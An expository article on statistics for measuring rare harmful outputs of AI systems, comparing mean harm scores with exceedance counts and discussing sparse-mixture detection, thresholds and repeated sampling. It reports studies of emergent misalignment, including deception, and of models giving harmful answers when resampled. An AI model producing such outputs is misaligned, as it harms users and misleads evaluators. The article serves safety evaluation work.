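# Measuring rare harmful outputs of AI systems with tail-event metrics

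## Harm scores, averages and counts of extreme outputs

A tail-event metric measures how often an AI system produces an output at the harmful extreme of its behaviour. Evaluators need such metrics for systems that behave well nearly all the time but might cause harm once in a thousand or once in a million uses. For example, an assistant that normally refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas might occasionally give usable instructions. The more familiar metric is the average harmfulness score of a batch of outputs, which evaluators compare with the average for the previous version of the model. Both metrics are calculated from the same scores, but one can rise while the other falls.

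Developers also mostly train for the average. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats this as the root of the problem, because training that maximises average-case performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very damaging events. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that is generally safe but must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. A good average over ordinary projects is weak evidence that the assistant meets that requirement.

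### From a prompt to a number

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over all possible words (strictly, over tokens, which are words or parts of words). To write a response, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because each token is drawn at random, a prompt has a distribution of possible responses, some common and some extremely rare. Raising a setting called the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

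A model's answers to the same request can vary enough to change the outcome of a safety test. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of draws). A language model then labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests did not get the same label all 20 times. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. Some of this variation comes from changing the temperature, but when the temperature was held at 1.0 and only the seed varied, the label still changed for 12.6 to 23.6 percent of requests. Even at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical, it changed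 for 5 to 12 percent. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the labelling model.

A single response is one sample of a model's behavior. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each response as a yes/no trial with a fixed probability of failure for a given model, prompt and temperature. Standard safety benchmarks typically sample only one response per prompt.

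*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, the finding that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Its benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to dangerous content. For each open-ended prompt, the researchers sample ten responses at temperature 1.0. Two language models rate every response from 0 to 100, once for the behaviour in question and once for coherence. The researchers exclude responses with a coherence rating of 50 or less, because incoherence shows a loss of ability and not necessarily a turn towards harmful behaviour. Of the remaining responses, those with a behaviour rating below 30 count as misaligned. Their share is the model's rate for that behaviour, which the researchers compare with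 the same model's rate on the same prompts before the extra training.

The *scorer*, which assigns the number, can be a language model acting as judge (as here), a trained classifier or a person. The *harm score* is the number it gives to one output, with higher numbers for more harmful outputs. EMERGE's ratings run the other way, with 100 for full alignment. Subtracting them from 100 gives harm scores, so its cut-off of 30 becomes a harm score of 70. The direction is a convention, but it varies between papers and is easy to misread. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for comparing scorers, converts all their scores so that higher means more harmful, and maps yes/no verdicts to 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

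The *threshold* is the harm score from which an output counts as a harmful event. An output whose score reaches or passes it is an *exceedance*, and the *exceedance rate* is the share of outputs that are exceedances. For $N$ outputs with harm scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{exceedance rate} = \frac{\text{number of outputs with } s_i \ge t}{N}.$$

The *baseline* is the model or period that one measures a change against. The *mean shift* is the difference between the average harm scores of two models, or of one model at two times.

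A reported rate depends on whether the denominator $N$ includes refusals. Domingues and colleagues include them when measuring dangerous content, since refusing is the right response. They exclude them when measuring hallucination, because a refusal makes no factual statement that a judge could check. If a model refuses half of its prompts, excluding refusals doubles its hallucination rate, even though its false answers are the same.

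### The two measures on ten scores

In this invented example, an evaluator draws ten outputs from a baseline model and ten from a new version, then scores each for harm from 0 to 100, with the threshold for extreme outputs at 75.

| Model | Harm scores, lowest to highest | Average | Exceedances | Exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12, 15, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24, 25, 30, 34 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
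| New version | 4, 5, 6, 8, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 90 | 17 | 1 | 10% |

The mean shift is 17 − 22 = −5, so the new version is less harmful on average. Nine of its ten outputs are milder than typical baseline outputs, but one scored 90, which raised the exceedance rate from 0 to 10 percent. Both figures are correct, but they differ because many small improvements can outweigh one extreme output in the average, while the exceedance rate isn't affected by changes below 75.

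The average can also detect a change that the exceedance rate misses, such as a model becoming somewhat worse across the board. Adding 10 points to each of the baseline's scores raises the average from 22 to 32, but the highest score is then only 44, so the exceedance rate at a threshold of 75 stays at zero. The result also depends on the threshold. At 30 instead of 75, the baseline in the table has two exceedances and the new version has one, so the count, like the average, favours the new version. Ten outputs are far too few to draw conclusions about a real model, and which measure detects a real change sooner depends on the shape of the change and the size of the sample.

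The contrast exists only for graded scores. If the scorer can answer only yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, the average score is the number of ones divided by the number of outputs, which is the exceedance rate. If we recode the table this way, the baseline becomes ten zeros, with an average of 0, and the new version becomes nine zeros and a one, with an average of 0.1. The mean shift and the change in the exceedance rate are then both 0.1. Many papers report an "average harmfulness" that is really the mean of yes/no verdicts, and so is already an exceedance rate. The catastrophe detector that the Alignment Research Center imagines for its engineering assistant also returns 1 or 0, and the quantity of interest is the probability of a 1. Converting graded scores to yes/no verdicts loses detail. With a threshold of 75, scores of 76 and 100 both become 1, while a 74 becomes 0.

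### A threshold on outputs or on prompts

So far the threshold has applied to the score of a single output. Some researchers set a second threshold on the *per-prompt harm probability*, which is the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt is harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that each output gives only a yes/no signal, but the underlying probability is continuous, so a prompt can carry measurable risk even when every response so far has been harmless.

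Jones and colleagues define the behaviour frequency as the share of prompts for which this probability is above some level. They intend it for risks that concentrate in particular prompts, where a prompt should count only if it routinely brings out the behaviour.

The output and prompt levels need separate treatment, as two hypothetical models show. Model X responds harmfully to each of 100 prompts 1 percent of the time. Model Y always responds harmfully to one of those prompts and never to the other 99. Over many samples, both have an exceedance rate of 1 percent. If the threshold for per-prompt harm probability is 0.5, no prompts exceed it for X and one does for Y. If the threshold is 0.005, all 100 prompts exceed it for X and still only one does for Y.

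An evaluator who wants to know what share of responses will be harmful needs the threshold on outputs. Finding out how many prompts are dangerous, and how reliably they produce harmful responses, also requires the threshold on prompts. The remedies for X and Y differ too. Y's developer has one vulnerability to find and fix, and a test that includes that prompt will reveal it at the first attempt. X has no specific vulnerability to fix, and anyone who repeats any of the questions a few hundred times will probably get a harmful answer.

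A pooled failure rate cannot show whether many prompts fail occasionally or a few fail every time. With 100 responses per prompt at each temperature, Broadwater found failures in about 5.5 percent of responses at temperature 0 and 7.6 percent at temperature 1.0. Broadwater takes the failures at temperature 0 as a sign that unsafe behaviour is random even under the most conservative setting. That may be right, but a handful of prompts that fail on every attempt would produce the same 5.5 percent, and this seems at least as likely at temperature 0.

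Telling the two apart requires many responses to each prompt. Domingues and colleagues draw ten per prompt, which is reasonable for estimating a rate pooled over hundreds of prompts. For a single prompt, though, ten responses can only give a rate in multiples of 0.1, and a prompt with a 1 percent probability of harm will produce ten harmless responses about nine times out of ten.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use both kinds of threshold in one study, and both lie between 0 and 1. Their judge gives each output a harm score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and an output counts as harmful from 0.75. They use these yes/no verdicts to estimate the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output, which they call query risk. Later they ask how likely it is that the worst of $n$ new prompts has a query risk above a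 chosen level. A "threshold of 0.75" would mean a fairly harmful answer if it applied to the harm score, but a prompt that yields harmful answers three times out of four if it applied to query risk.

The per-prompt probability is also specific to the prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 percent with the most dangerous paraphrase.

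### How small probabilities add up

A probability that looks negligible for one use can be close to a certainty over many. Let $p$ be the chance that one use produces a harmful output, and suppose that uses are independent. The chance that one use goes well is $1-p$, the chance that all of $n$ uses go well is $(1-p)^n$, and so the chance of at least one harmful output is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The expected number of harmful outputs is $np$. With $p$ at one in a million and $n$ at a million uses a day, the expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, because some days have more than one and about 37 percent have none. Over a week at the same rate, the chance of at least one rises to 99.9 percent. Angell and colleagues use the same daily example in a footnote and approximate the probability as $np = 1$, but this approximation works only when $np$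 is much smaller than 1.

Real services handle well over a million uses a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. The service then had roughly 700 million weekly users; by December 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). At the 2025 volume, a harm probability of one in a million per message would mean some 2,600 harmful responses a day. At one in a billion, the chance of at least one a day would still be 93 percent. These figures illustrate scale and are not estimates for ChatGPT. Here $p$ is an average over all traffic, most of which consists of requests for practical guidance, information and help with writing, so a rate that a laboratory measures on deliberately harmful prompts cannot be used in its place.

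Nor is $p$ the same for every prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore give each of the $n$ prompts its own probability $p_i$ and write the chance of at least one harmful output as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

the quantity that a forecast for deployment has to supply from a much smaller test. Independence is a simplification as well. When a trick for getting round a model's safeguards spreads online, harmful outputs arrive in bursts. For the same expected number, bursts make a day with none more likely and the bad days worse.

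The formula also applies when one person asks the same question repeatedly. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, with no tricks added, and compared a single greedy response to each with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74.0 percent. The figures were 1.6 and 63.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3 and 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. The Llama and Qwen models therefore tie on the single-response test but differ by about ten percentage points when sampled repeatedly.

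The 74 percent is the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws, not the rate of harmful responses. A prompt is almost certain to be counted if its harm probability is one in a thousand, but has a 63 percent chance at one in ten thousand and less than a 10 percent chance at one in a hundred thousand. The measure therefore roughly separates prompts with a harm probability above about one in ten thousand from those below it, and more draws would lower that threshold. The result also depends heavily on the judge, because a prompt is counted even if the judge wrongly flags just one of 10,000 harmless responses.

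## When a count detects a change that the average misses

Suppose a developer updates an assistant, and nearly all of its answers stay as they were while a small group becomes much worse. Statisticians describe this with a mixture model. A share $\varepsilon$ of the new version's harm scores comes from a harmful distribution $P_1$, and the rest still follow the baseline distribution $P_0$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_0+\varepsilon\,P_1 .$$

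With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, one output in 200 comes from the harmful group. The same model also covers a shift in every output, when $\varepsilon = 1$.

Small groups like this occur in language models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied responses that run far too long and responses that repeat endlessly. Both are rare under ordinary prompts, so an average-case evaluation does not reveal them. How well an average or a count reveals a change depends on how far the change moves that measure relative to how much the measure varies by chance.

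### Signal and noise

Take $n$ independent outputs from the new version, and assume for now that the evaluator knows the baseline distribution exactly. Let $D$ be the gap between the average scores of $P_1$ and $P_0$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of baseline scores. The change raises the expected average by $\varepsilon D$. By chance alone, the average of $n$ baseline outputs varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the rise by the chance variation gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean:

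$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon D}{\sigma}.$$

For the count, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the exceedance rates of the two distributions at the chosen threshold. The expected number of exceedances rises from $np_0$ by $n\varepsilon(p_1-p_0)$, and the baseline count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}$. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon\,(p_1-p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

Each ratio is the z-score that the change will typically produce, meaning the number of standard deviations between the measure and its baseline value. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a z-score above 1.645 occurs by chance 5 percent of the time. A test with that threshold will usually miss a change with a ratio of 1 and nearly always detect one with a ratio of 4.

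Both expressions contain $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, which cancels when we compare them. The count has the higher ratio when

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} > \frac{D}{\sigma}.$$

At a fixed threshold, the shapes of the two distributions and the position of the threshold determine which measure has the higher ratio, regardless of the sample size or how rare the harmful outputs are. The left side is large when baseline outputs almost never reach the threshold and harmful ones usually do.

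In practice the evaluator has to sample the baseline too, which adds noise. If the evaluator samples the same number of outputs from each model, both ratios fall by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so their relative size stays the same.

The mean averages the scores themselves and the exceedance rate averages yes/no verdicts, but an evaluator could average any other function of the score. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, proved a limit that holds for every such function. Their subject is contamination, where an unknown share of a benchmark's questions was in a model's training data, and the mathematics is the same mixture. They call the ratio without its factor $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ the efficacy, and show that it can never exceed a number $\rho$, where

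$$\rho^2=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{P_1}{P_0}-1\right)^2\right]$$

measures how far the two distributions differ. Only one kind of function reaches the limit: the likelihood ratio $P_1/P_0$, up to rescaling. To use it, an evaluator would have to know in advance what the harmful scores look like. The mean and the count are both cruder substitutes that need less knowledge.

### Two changes in 2,000 outputs

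In this example, the baseline scores follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3. A baseline output reaches the threshold with probability 0.00135, so an evaluator who draws 2,000 outputs expects 2.7 of them to reach it. The table compares two changes to this baseline. The chances of detection are for a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

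| | A rare harmful group | A small shift of every output |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | 0.5 percent of outputs move to a normal distribution centred on 4 | every score rises by 0.1 |
| Ratio for the mean | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Chance that the mean test detects it | 23% | 99.8% |
| Expected exceedances | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| Ratio for the count | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the count test detects it | 93% | 8% |

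The rare group's roughly ten outputs raise the average by only 0.02, less than its chance variation, but quadruple the number of exceedances. The small shift moves the average by 0.1, more than four times its chance variation, but adds only one exceedance on average. An evaluator who saw four exceedances would have no reason for concern, because the unchanged baseline produces four or more 29 percent of the time.

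The normal approximation is poor for counts this small, so the chances of detection for the count come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events, given the expected number. With 2.7 expected, six or more exceedances occur 5.7 percent of the time and seven or more 2.1 percent of the time, so the threshold for a 5 percent test is seven. Eleven or more occur about once in 8,000 samples. Treating the ratio of 5.1 as a z-score would have suggested one in six million.

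The same problem affects planning. By the usual normal formula, an evaluator who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rare group needs about 15,500 outputs with the mean and about 470 with the count. But under the Poisson distribution, the count test has only a 49 percent chance of success at 470 outputs, and it needs about 1,000 to reach 80 percent. That is still about a fifteenth of what the mean needs, but twice the formula's estimate. Shihab and colleagues found this kind of failure in real audits, where sample sizes from the normal formula were unreliable in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. Their remedy was to simulate the actual test beforehand.

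### When the average does as well

The mean was poor at detecting changes in the rare group because the scores of ordinary outputs varied so much. Many scorers produce less variation. For example, if a model refuses most of the prompts in a test and the judge gives every refusal the lowest score, the harmless outputs add almost no noise to the mean.

Suppose outputs are scored from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 75. In the baseline, 0.135 percent of outputs score 80 and the rest are harmless. The new version moves another 0.5 percent of its outputs to 80, and the evaluator again draws 2,000. The ratio for the count is 6.1 for any distribution of harmless scores below 75. The ratio for the mean is 5.7, nearly as high, if the harmless scores cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, but only 1.1 if they scatter around 30 with a standard deviation of 10.

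Counting has an advantage because it ignores variation among harmless outputs. If harmless outputs all score the same, the mean may be the better metric, since it also reflects whether the harmful outputs score 80 or 100.

If the baseline never reaches the threshold, then $p_0 = 0$ and the formula for the count divides by zero. In this case, a single exceedance proves that the model has changed, provided the scorer made no mistake.

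### The detection boundary

A harmful group can be so rare and so mild that no test can find it. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) recounts that the statisticians Ingster and Jin independently found this limit for normal distributions. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) then gave a practical test that reaches it. One of the paper's motivating cases was the first days of a bioweapon attack, when a few of many monitored places report slightly more of some symptom than usual.

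In their model the baseline is again standard normal, and the harmful group has the same spread but is centred on $\mu$. Two parameters describe the group in relation to the sample size:

$$\varepsilon=n^{-\beta},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

The rarity parameter $\beta$ runs from 1/2, where the group makes up a share $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the outputs, to 1, where the sample contains about one harmful output. The strength parameter $r$ runs from 0 to 1. At $r = 1$ the group is centred on $\sqrt{2\log n}$, roughly the highest score that $n$ baseline outputs will produce (about 3.9 for 2,000 outputs). The detection boundary is

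$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

As $n$ grows, the best possible test makes fewer errors of either kind if $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, but every test ends up no better than guessing if $r$ is below it.

The mean fails throughout this range. In terms of the two parameters, its signal-to-noise ratio is $n^{1/2-\beta}\sqrt{2r\log n}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows whenever $\beta$ is greater than 1/2. This is why, as a rule of thumb, an average cannot reveal a group whose share is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That threshold is 2.2 percent (45 outputs) for 2,000 outputs and 0.1 percent (1,000 outputs) for a million. The rule assumes that the harmful scores are not extraordinarily high, since one large enough score can move any average. Donoho and Jin prove a similar failure for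 Fisher's method, which combines test results by adding the logarithms of their p-values.

A count at a fixed threshold contains the same factor $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, so it may seem that it should fail too. It succeeds because a larger sample allows a higher threshold. Set the threshold at $\sqrt{2q\log n}$, with $q$ at least as large as $r$. Ignoring factors that change slowly with $n$, a baseline output reaches it with probability $n^{-q}$ and a harmful one with probability $n^{-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$. The ratio for the count then grows or shrinks as

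$$n^{\,(1+q)/2-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

The exponent is largest at $q=4r$, where it equals $r-(\beta-\tfrac12)$. It is positive exactly when $r$ exceeds $\beta-\tfrac12$, which is the upper line of the boundary. If $r$ is greater than 1/4, $q=4r$ would put the threshold beyond anything in the sample, so the best choice is $q=1$. The exponent is then $(1-\beta)-(1-\sqrt r)^2$, and requiring it to be positive gives the lower line.

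Since $q=4r$ corresponds to a threshold of $2\mu$, the best counting threshold is twice the centre of the harmful group's scores. Most harmful outputs score below that threshold, but the number of baseline outputs falls even faster as the threshold rises. In one simulation, Donoho and Jin placed 1,000 scores centred on 2.04 among a million. The mean then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.0, compared with 3.4 for a count of scores above 2.04. For a count above 4.08, the ratio is 4.4, because the harmful scores raise the expected count from about 23 to 43.

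The limit from Shihab and colleagues also gives the upper line. Under that limit, no test can detect a share much smaller than $1/(\rho\sqrt n)$. For two normal distributions a distance $\mu$ apart, $\rho^2=e^{\mu^2}-1$, so $\rho$ is roughly $n^r$ and the limit is roughly $n^{-(1/2+r)}$.

These results describe the limit as $n$ grows, and they can be far too optimistic for realistic samples. A group making up 0.5 percent of 2,000 outputs has $\beta\approx0.70$, so the formula puts the boundary at $\mu\approx1.7$. But with the group's scores centred there, the expected number of scores above $2\mu$ rises only from about 0.5 to 1.0, which is too small a change to detect. Donoho and Jin acknowledge the problem. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, the expected standardised count is still below their theoretical cut-off at ten billion observations. The formula is useful for understanding which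 method suits which kind of change, but not for choosing a sample size.

For shares above $1/\sqrt n$, *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) gives a smallest detectable shift of order $n^{\beta-1/2}$, which shrinks as the sample grows. At a shift of this size, the mean's ratio $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\mu$ no longer shrinks with $n$, so the plain average detects these common changes as well as any test, up to a constant factor.

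The boundary moves again if harmful scores are more spread out than baseline ones. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) includes a case in which the harmful group has the same average as the baseline but a larger variance. If its standard deviation is twice the baseline's, the group is detectable in principle down to a share of $n^{-3/4}$, or about 32 outputs in a sample of a million. Comparing averages would not detect the group at any sample size, because the mean shift is zero.

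### Higher criticism

The best threshold depends on $\mu$, which the evaluator doesn't know, so higher criticism tries many thresholds. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) repeats his story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is excited to find 11 significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed to standardise the difference between the observed and expected counts, which here gives −0.43, and to treat a value of 2 or more as evidence that there are more significant results than chance would explain.

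Tukey's statistic is a count at one fixed threshold. Donoho and Jin calculate it at every threshold and keep the largest value. Applied to harm scores, the procedure starts by converting each score to a p-value, which is the probability that a baseline output scores at least as high. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$. When the threshold is at the $i$-th highest score, the observed exceedance rate is $i/n$ and the expected rate is $p_{(i)}$. The statistic is

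$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_i\ \frac{\sqrt n\,\left(i/n-p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}},$$

with $i$ running up to about half the sample. Donoho and Jin prove that, as the sample grows, this test detects every group above the boundary, although it uses neither $\beta$ nor $r$. Looking only at the single highest score is equally good when $\beta$ is above 3/4 but clearly worse for more common groups.

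Searching over thresholds requires a higher cut-off for significance, because the largest of many noisy values is often large by chance. In the simulations that Donoho and Jin report, the 5 percent cut-off is about 3.2 for samples of 1,000 to 5,000, compared with 1.645 for a single standardised count under the normal approximation. In the example with the rare group, reaching 3.2 at threshold 3 takes eight exceedances instead of seven, and the chance of seeing that many falls from 93 to 86 percent. That loss seems small, given that the search removes the need to guess the threshold.

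The cut-off of 3.2 applies to a version of the statistic that ignores p-values below $1/n$. Without that restriction, one extremely high baseline score can dominate the statistic, and the cut-off rises to nearly 5 at the 5 percent level and about 30 at the 0.1 percent level. Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, calculates that restricting the range further reduces power. The loss is severe when a wide band of the highest thresholds is left out and the group is very rare, and small when the lower thresholds are left out and the group is moderately rare. Qiu also derives cut-offs for correlated observations, which matter for language models because several responses to one prompt are not independent evidence about the model as a whole.

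*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) shows that a two-sample version of higher criticism reaches the same boundary, so the evaluator need not know the baseline distribution. A related statistic by Berk and Jones, which measures each discrepancy differently, also reaches it. *Large-scale inference with block structure* describes the Berk-Jones statistic as apparently performing better than higher criticism in finite samples, though Donoho and Jin preferred their own statistic.

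Researchers have also tested the theory on language-model text, in the detection of watermarks. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens. Editing the text erases the pattern from some tokens, leaving a mixture of marked and unmarked ones. Existing detectors add up the evidence from all tokens. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) measured one such detector on 400-token texts. Its detection rate fell from 87.8 to 64.7 percent when they replaced 5 percent of the tokens with synonyms, and to 30.2 percent when they replaced the 5 percent that carried the strongest signal.

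Li and colleagues then let the share of marked tokens shrink as $n^{-p}$ and the signal in each token weaken at a rate set by a second exponent, $q$ (unrelated to the $q$ above). Detectors based on sums can work only when $q+p$ is below 1/2. A test that compares the whole distribution of p-values with the expected one, much as higher criticism does, works when $q+2p$ is below 1, and no test can do better. If $q=0.2$, sum-based detectors can work only when $p$ is below 0.3, while the distribution test works when $p$ is below 0.4.

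### Heavy tails

All of this relies on baseline scores becoming rare quickly as the threshold rises. If the baseline has a power-law tail, so that the probability of exceeding $t$ falls only as $t^{-a}$, raising the threshold removes baseline outputs too slowly. Arias-Castro and Ying (2019), in *Detection of sparse mixtures*, show that higher criticism then misses groups that a scan statistic can find. A scan statistic counts the scores inside a window, such as those between 50 and 51, and searches over windows. Roughly $n\mu^{-a}$ baseline scores exceed a threshold of $\mu$, but a narrow window at $\mu$ contains only about $n\mu^{-(a+1)}$ of them and still captures a good part of the harmful group.

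Arias-Castro and Ying write the shift as $\mu=n^{r/(a+1)}$ and find that detecting it with a count above a threshold requires $r>(1+1/a)(2\beta-1)$, while a count in a window requires only $r>2\beta-1$. With $n=30{,}000$, $\beta=0.6$ and $a=1$, the minimum shifts are about 7.9 and 2.8. In their simulations at this sample size, window counts performed better for baselines with the heaviest tails and threshold counts for those with lighter tails, although in theory window counts should perform better for all of them with enough data.

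How much this matters depends on the scorer. A judge's rating from 0 to 100 has a maximum, so it cannot have a power-law tail. An open-ended score, such as the number of tokens in a response, might have something close to one. Eshra and colleagues use token count to measure responses that run on too long. Counting the scores within a window is also an awkward safety metric. An excess of scores between 80 and 85 shows that the model has changed, but the count leaves out an output that scored 95.

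### Running both tests

An evaluator can also average only the upper part of the data, a middle option between averaging everything and counting only extremes. Yan, Zhuang and Feng (2026), in *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing*, simulated this for a related problem in industrial monitoring, where some of 200 measured variables shift at an unknown time. They summed only the strongest signals of change and varied how many they kept. When few variables had changed, keeping only an upper fraction was better than keeping all 200. When more variables had changed, the gain was smaller, and keeping too small a fraction lost a lot of power. The best number to keep was close to the number that had changed, which an evaluator doesn't know beforehand.

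In practice, they combined tests suited to few changes with tests suited to many. No method was best in every setting, but over most of the range the combination performed nearly as well as the better of its components. For the same reason, it makes sense to run both a mean test and a count test on harm scores. Either one alone would almost certainly miss one of the two changes in the table above, and both use the same scores, so the second test requires no further sampling.

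Running both tests at the 5 percent level can raise the overall chance of a false alarm to as much as 10 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to run each at 2.5 percent. In the example with 2,000 outputs, the correction has little effect. The count test still needs seven exceedances, because its actual false-alarm rate was only 2.1 percent, and the mean test's chance of detecting the small shift falls from 99.8 to 99.4 percent.

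The correction lowers the chance of detection further as the number of tests grows. An evaluator who runs both tests on eight kinds of bad behaviour, the number in the EMERGE benchmark, has 16 tests and must run each at a significance level of about 0.3 percent. The count test then needs nine exceedances, and its chance of detecting the rare group drops from 93 to 78 percent. The mean test's chance of detecting the small shift drops to 96 percent.

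Yan and colleagues use a different rule, the Cauchy combination, which transforms the p-values and averages them to produce a single result. It can be more sensitive than Bonferroni's correction, but *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (2026) shows that part of its apparent advantage can come from raising more false alarms than its nominal level allows. Evaluators can check for this by repeatedly splitting a batch of baseline outputs in two at random, comparing the halves as if they came from different models, and counting how often the combined test reports a change.

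## Choosing the threshold

The threshold of 3 in the 2,000-output example suited a harmful group centred on 4, but evaluators rarely know in advance where the harmful scores will lie. The table repeats the example at other thresholds, with everything else unchanged.

| Threshold | Expected exceedances, baseline | Expected exceedances, new version | Share of the new version's exceedances that come from the harmful group | Chance of detecting the change |
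|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 18% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 76% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.1 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 1.6 | almost 100% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.000002 | 0.2 | almost 100% | 20% |

At a threshold of 2, the ten or so harmful outputs are mixed with about 45 ordinary ones. At 6, any output above the threshold is certainly from the harmful group, but four samples in five contain no such output. Methods that extrapolate from the highest scores involve the same trade-off between excluding ordinary outputs and keeping enough harmful ones to measure.

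Exceedances also become rarer in real outputs as the threshold rises. Eshra and colleagues measured the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to artificially generated prompts at high reasoning effort. They estimated that 10 percent of prompts produce at least 878 tokens, 1 percent at least 1,719, 0.1 percent at least 8,118 and 0.03 percent at least 20,000. An evaluator with 1,000 such prompts would therefore expect 100 responses of at least 878 tokens and most likely none of at least 20,000.

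### What a score means

The most direct method is to describe the event that matters, such as instructions that a reader could follow to cause harm, and find the lowest score that fits the description. The evaluator then reads outputs on either side of that score to check that the scorer uses the scale as intended. Angell and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures compliance with forbidden requests. StrongREJECT's scale has only five points, so the threshold can't be finely adjusted. The only stricter threshold is 1, which would exclude every output that scored 0.75.

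A threshold in physical units is easier to interpret. Eshra and colleagues' threshold of 20,000 tokens is an amount of computation that somebody has to pay for, and it means roughly the same thing for any model.

Many scales define only their end points. In the emergent-misalignment tests in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the judge's instructions define 0 as totally misaligned with human values and 100 as totally aligned, but don't define any score in between. That includes 30, even though the standard cut-off for these tests is an alignment score below 30.

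Judges also tend to use only a few of the available scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that the judge's alignment scores took only about ten values, so the rate at a cut-off of 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. Partly for this reason, Nadaf's main measure instead compares the probabilities that the model assigns to prepared misaligned and aligned answers.

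### A quantile of the baseline

If the scale has no clear meaning, the evaluator can define "extreme" as a score the baseline rarely reaches. To do this, they score a batch of baseline outputs, sort them by score, and set the threshold at the score that only a chosen share reaches. With 1,000 outputs and a share of 1 percent, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* for a filter that scores prompts using a model's internal attention patterns. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of benign prompts should exceed it, and 5.7 percent did. When they aimed for 10 percent, 11.1 percent did.

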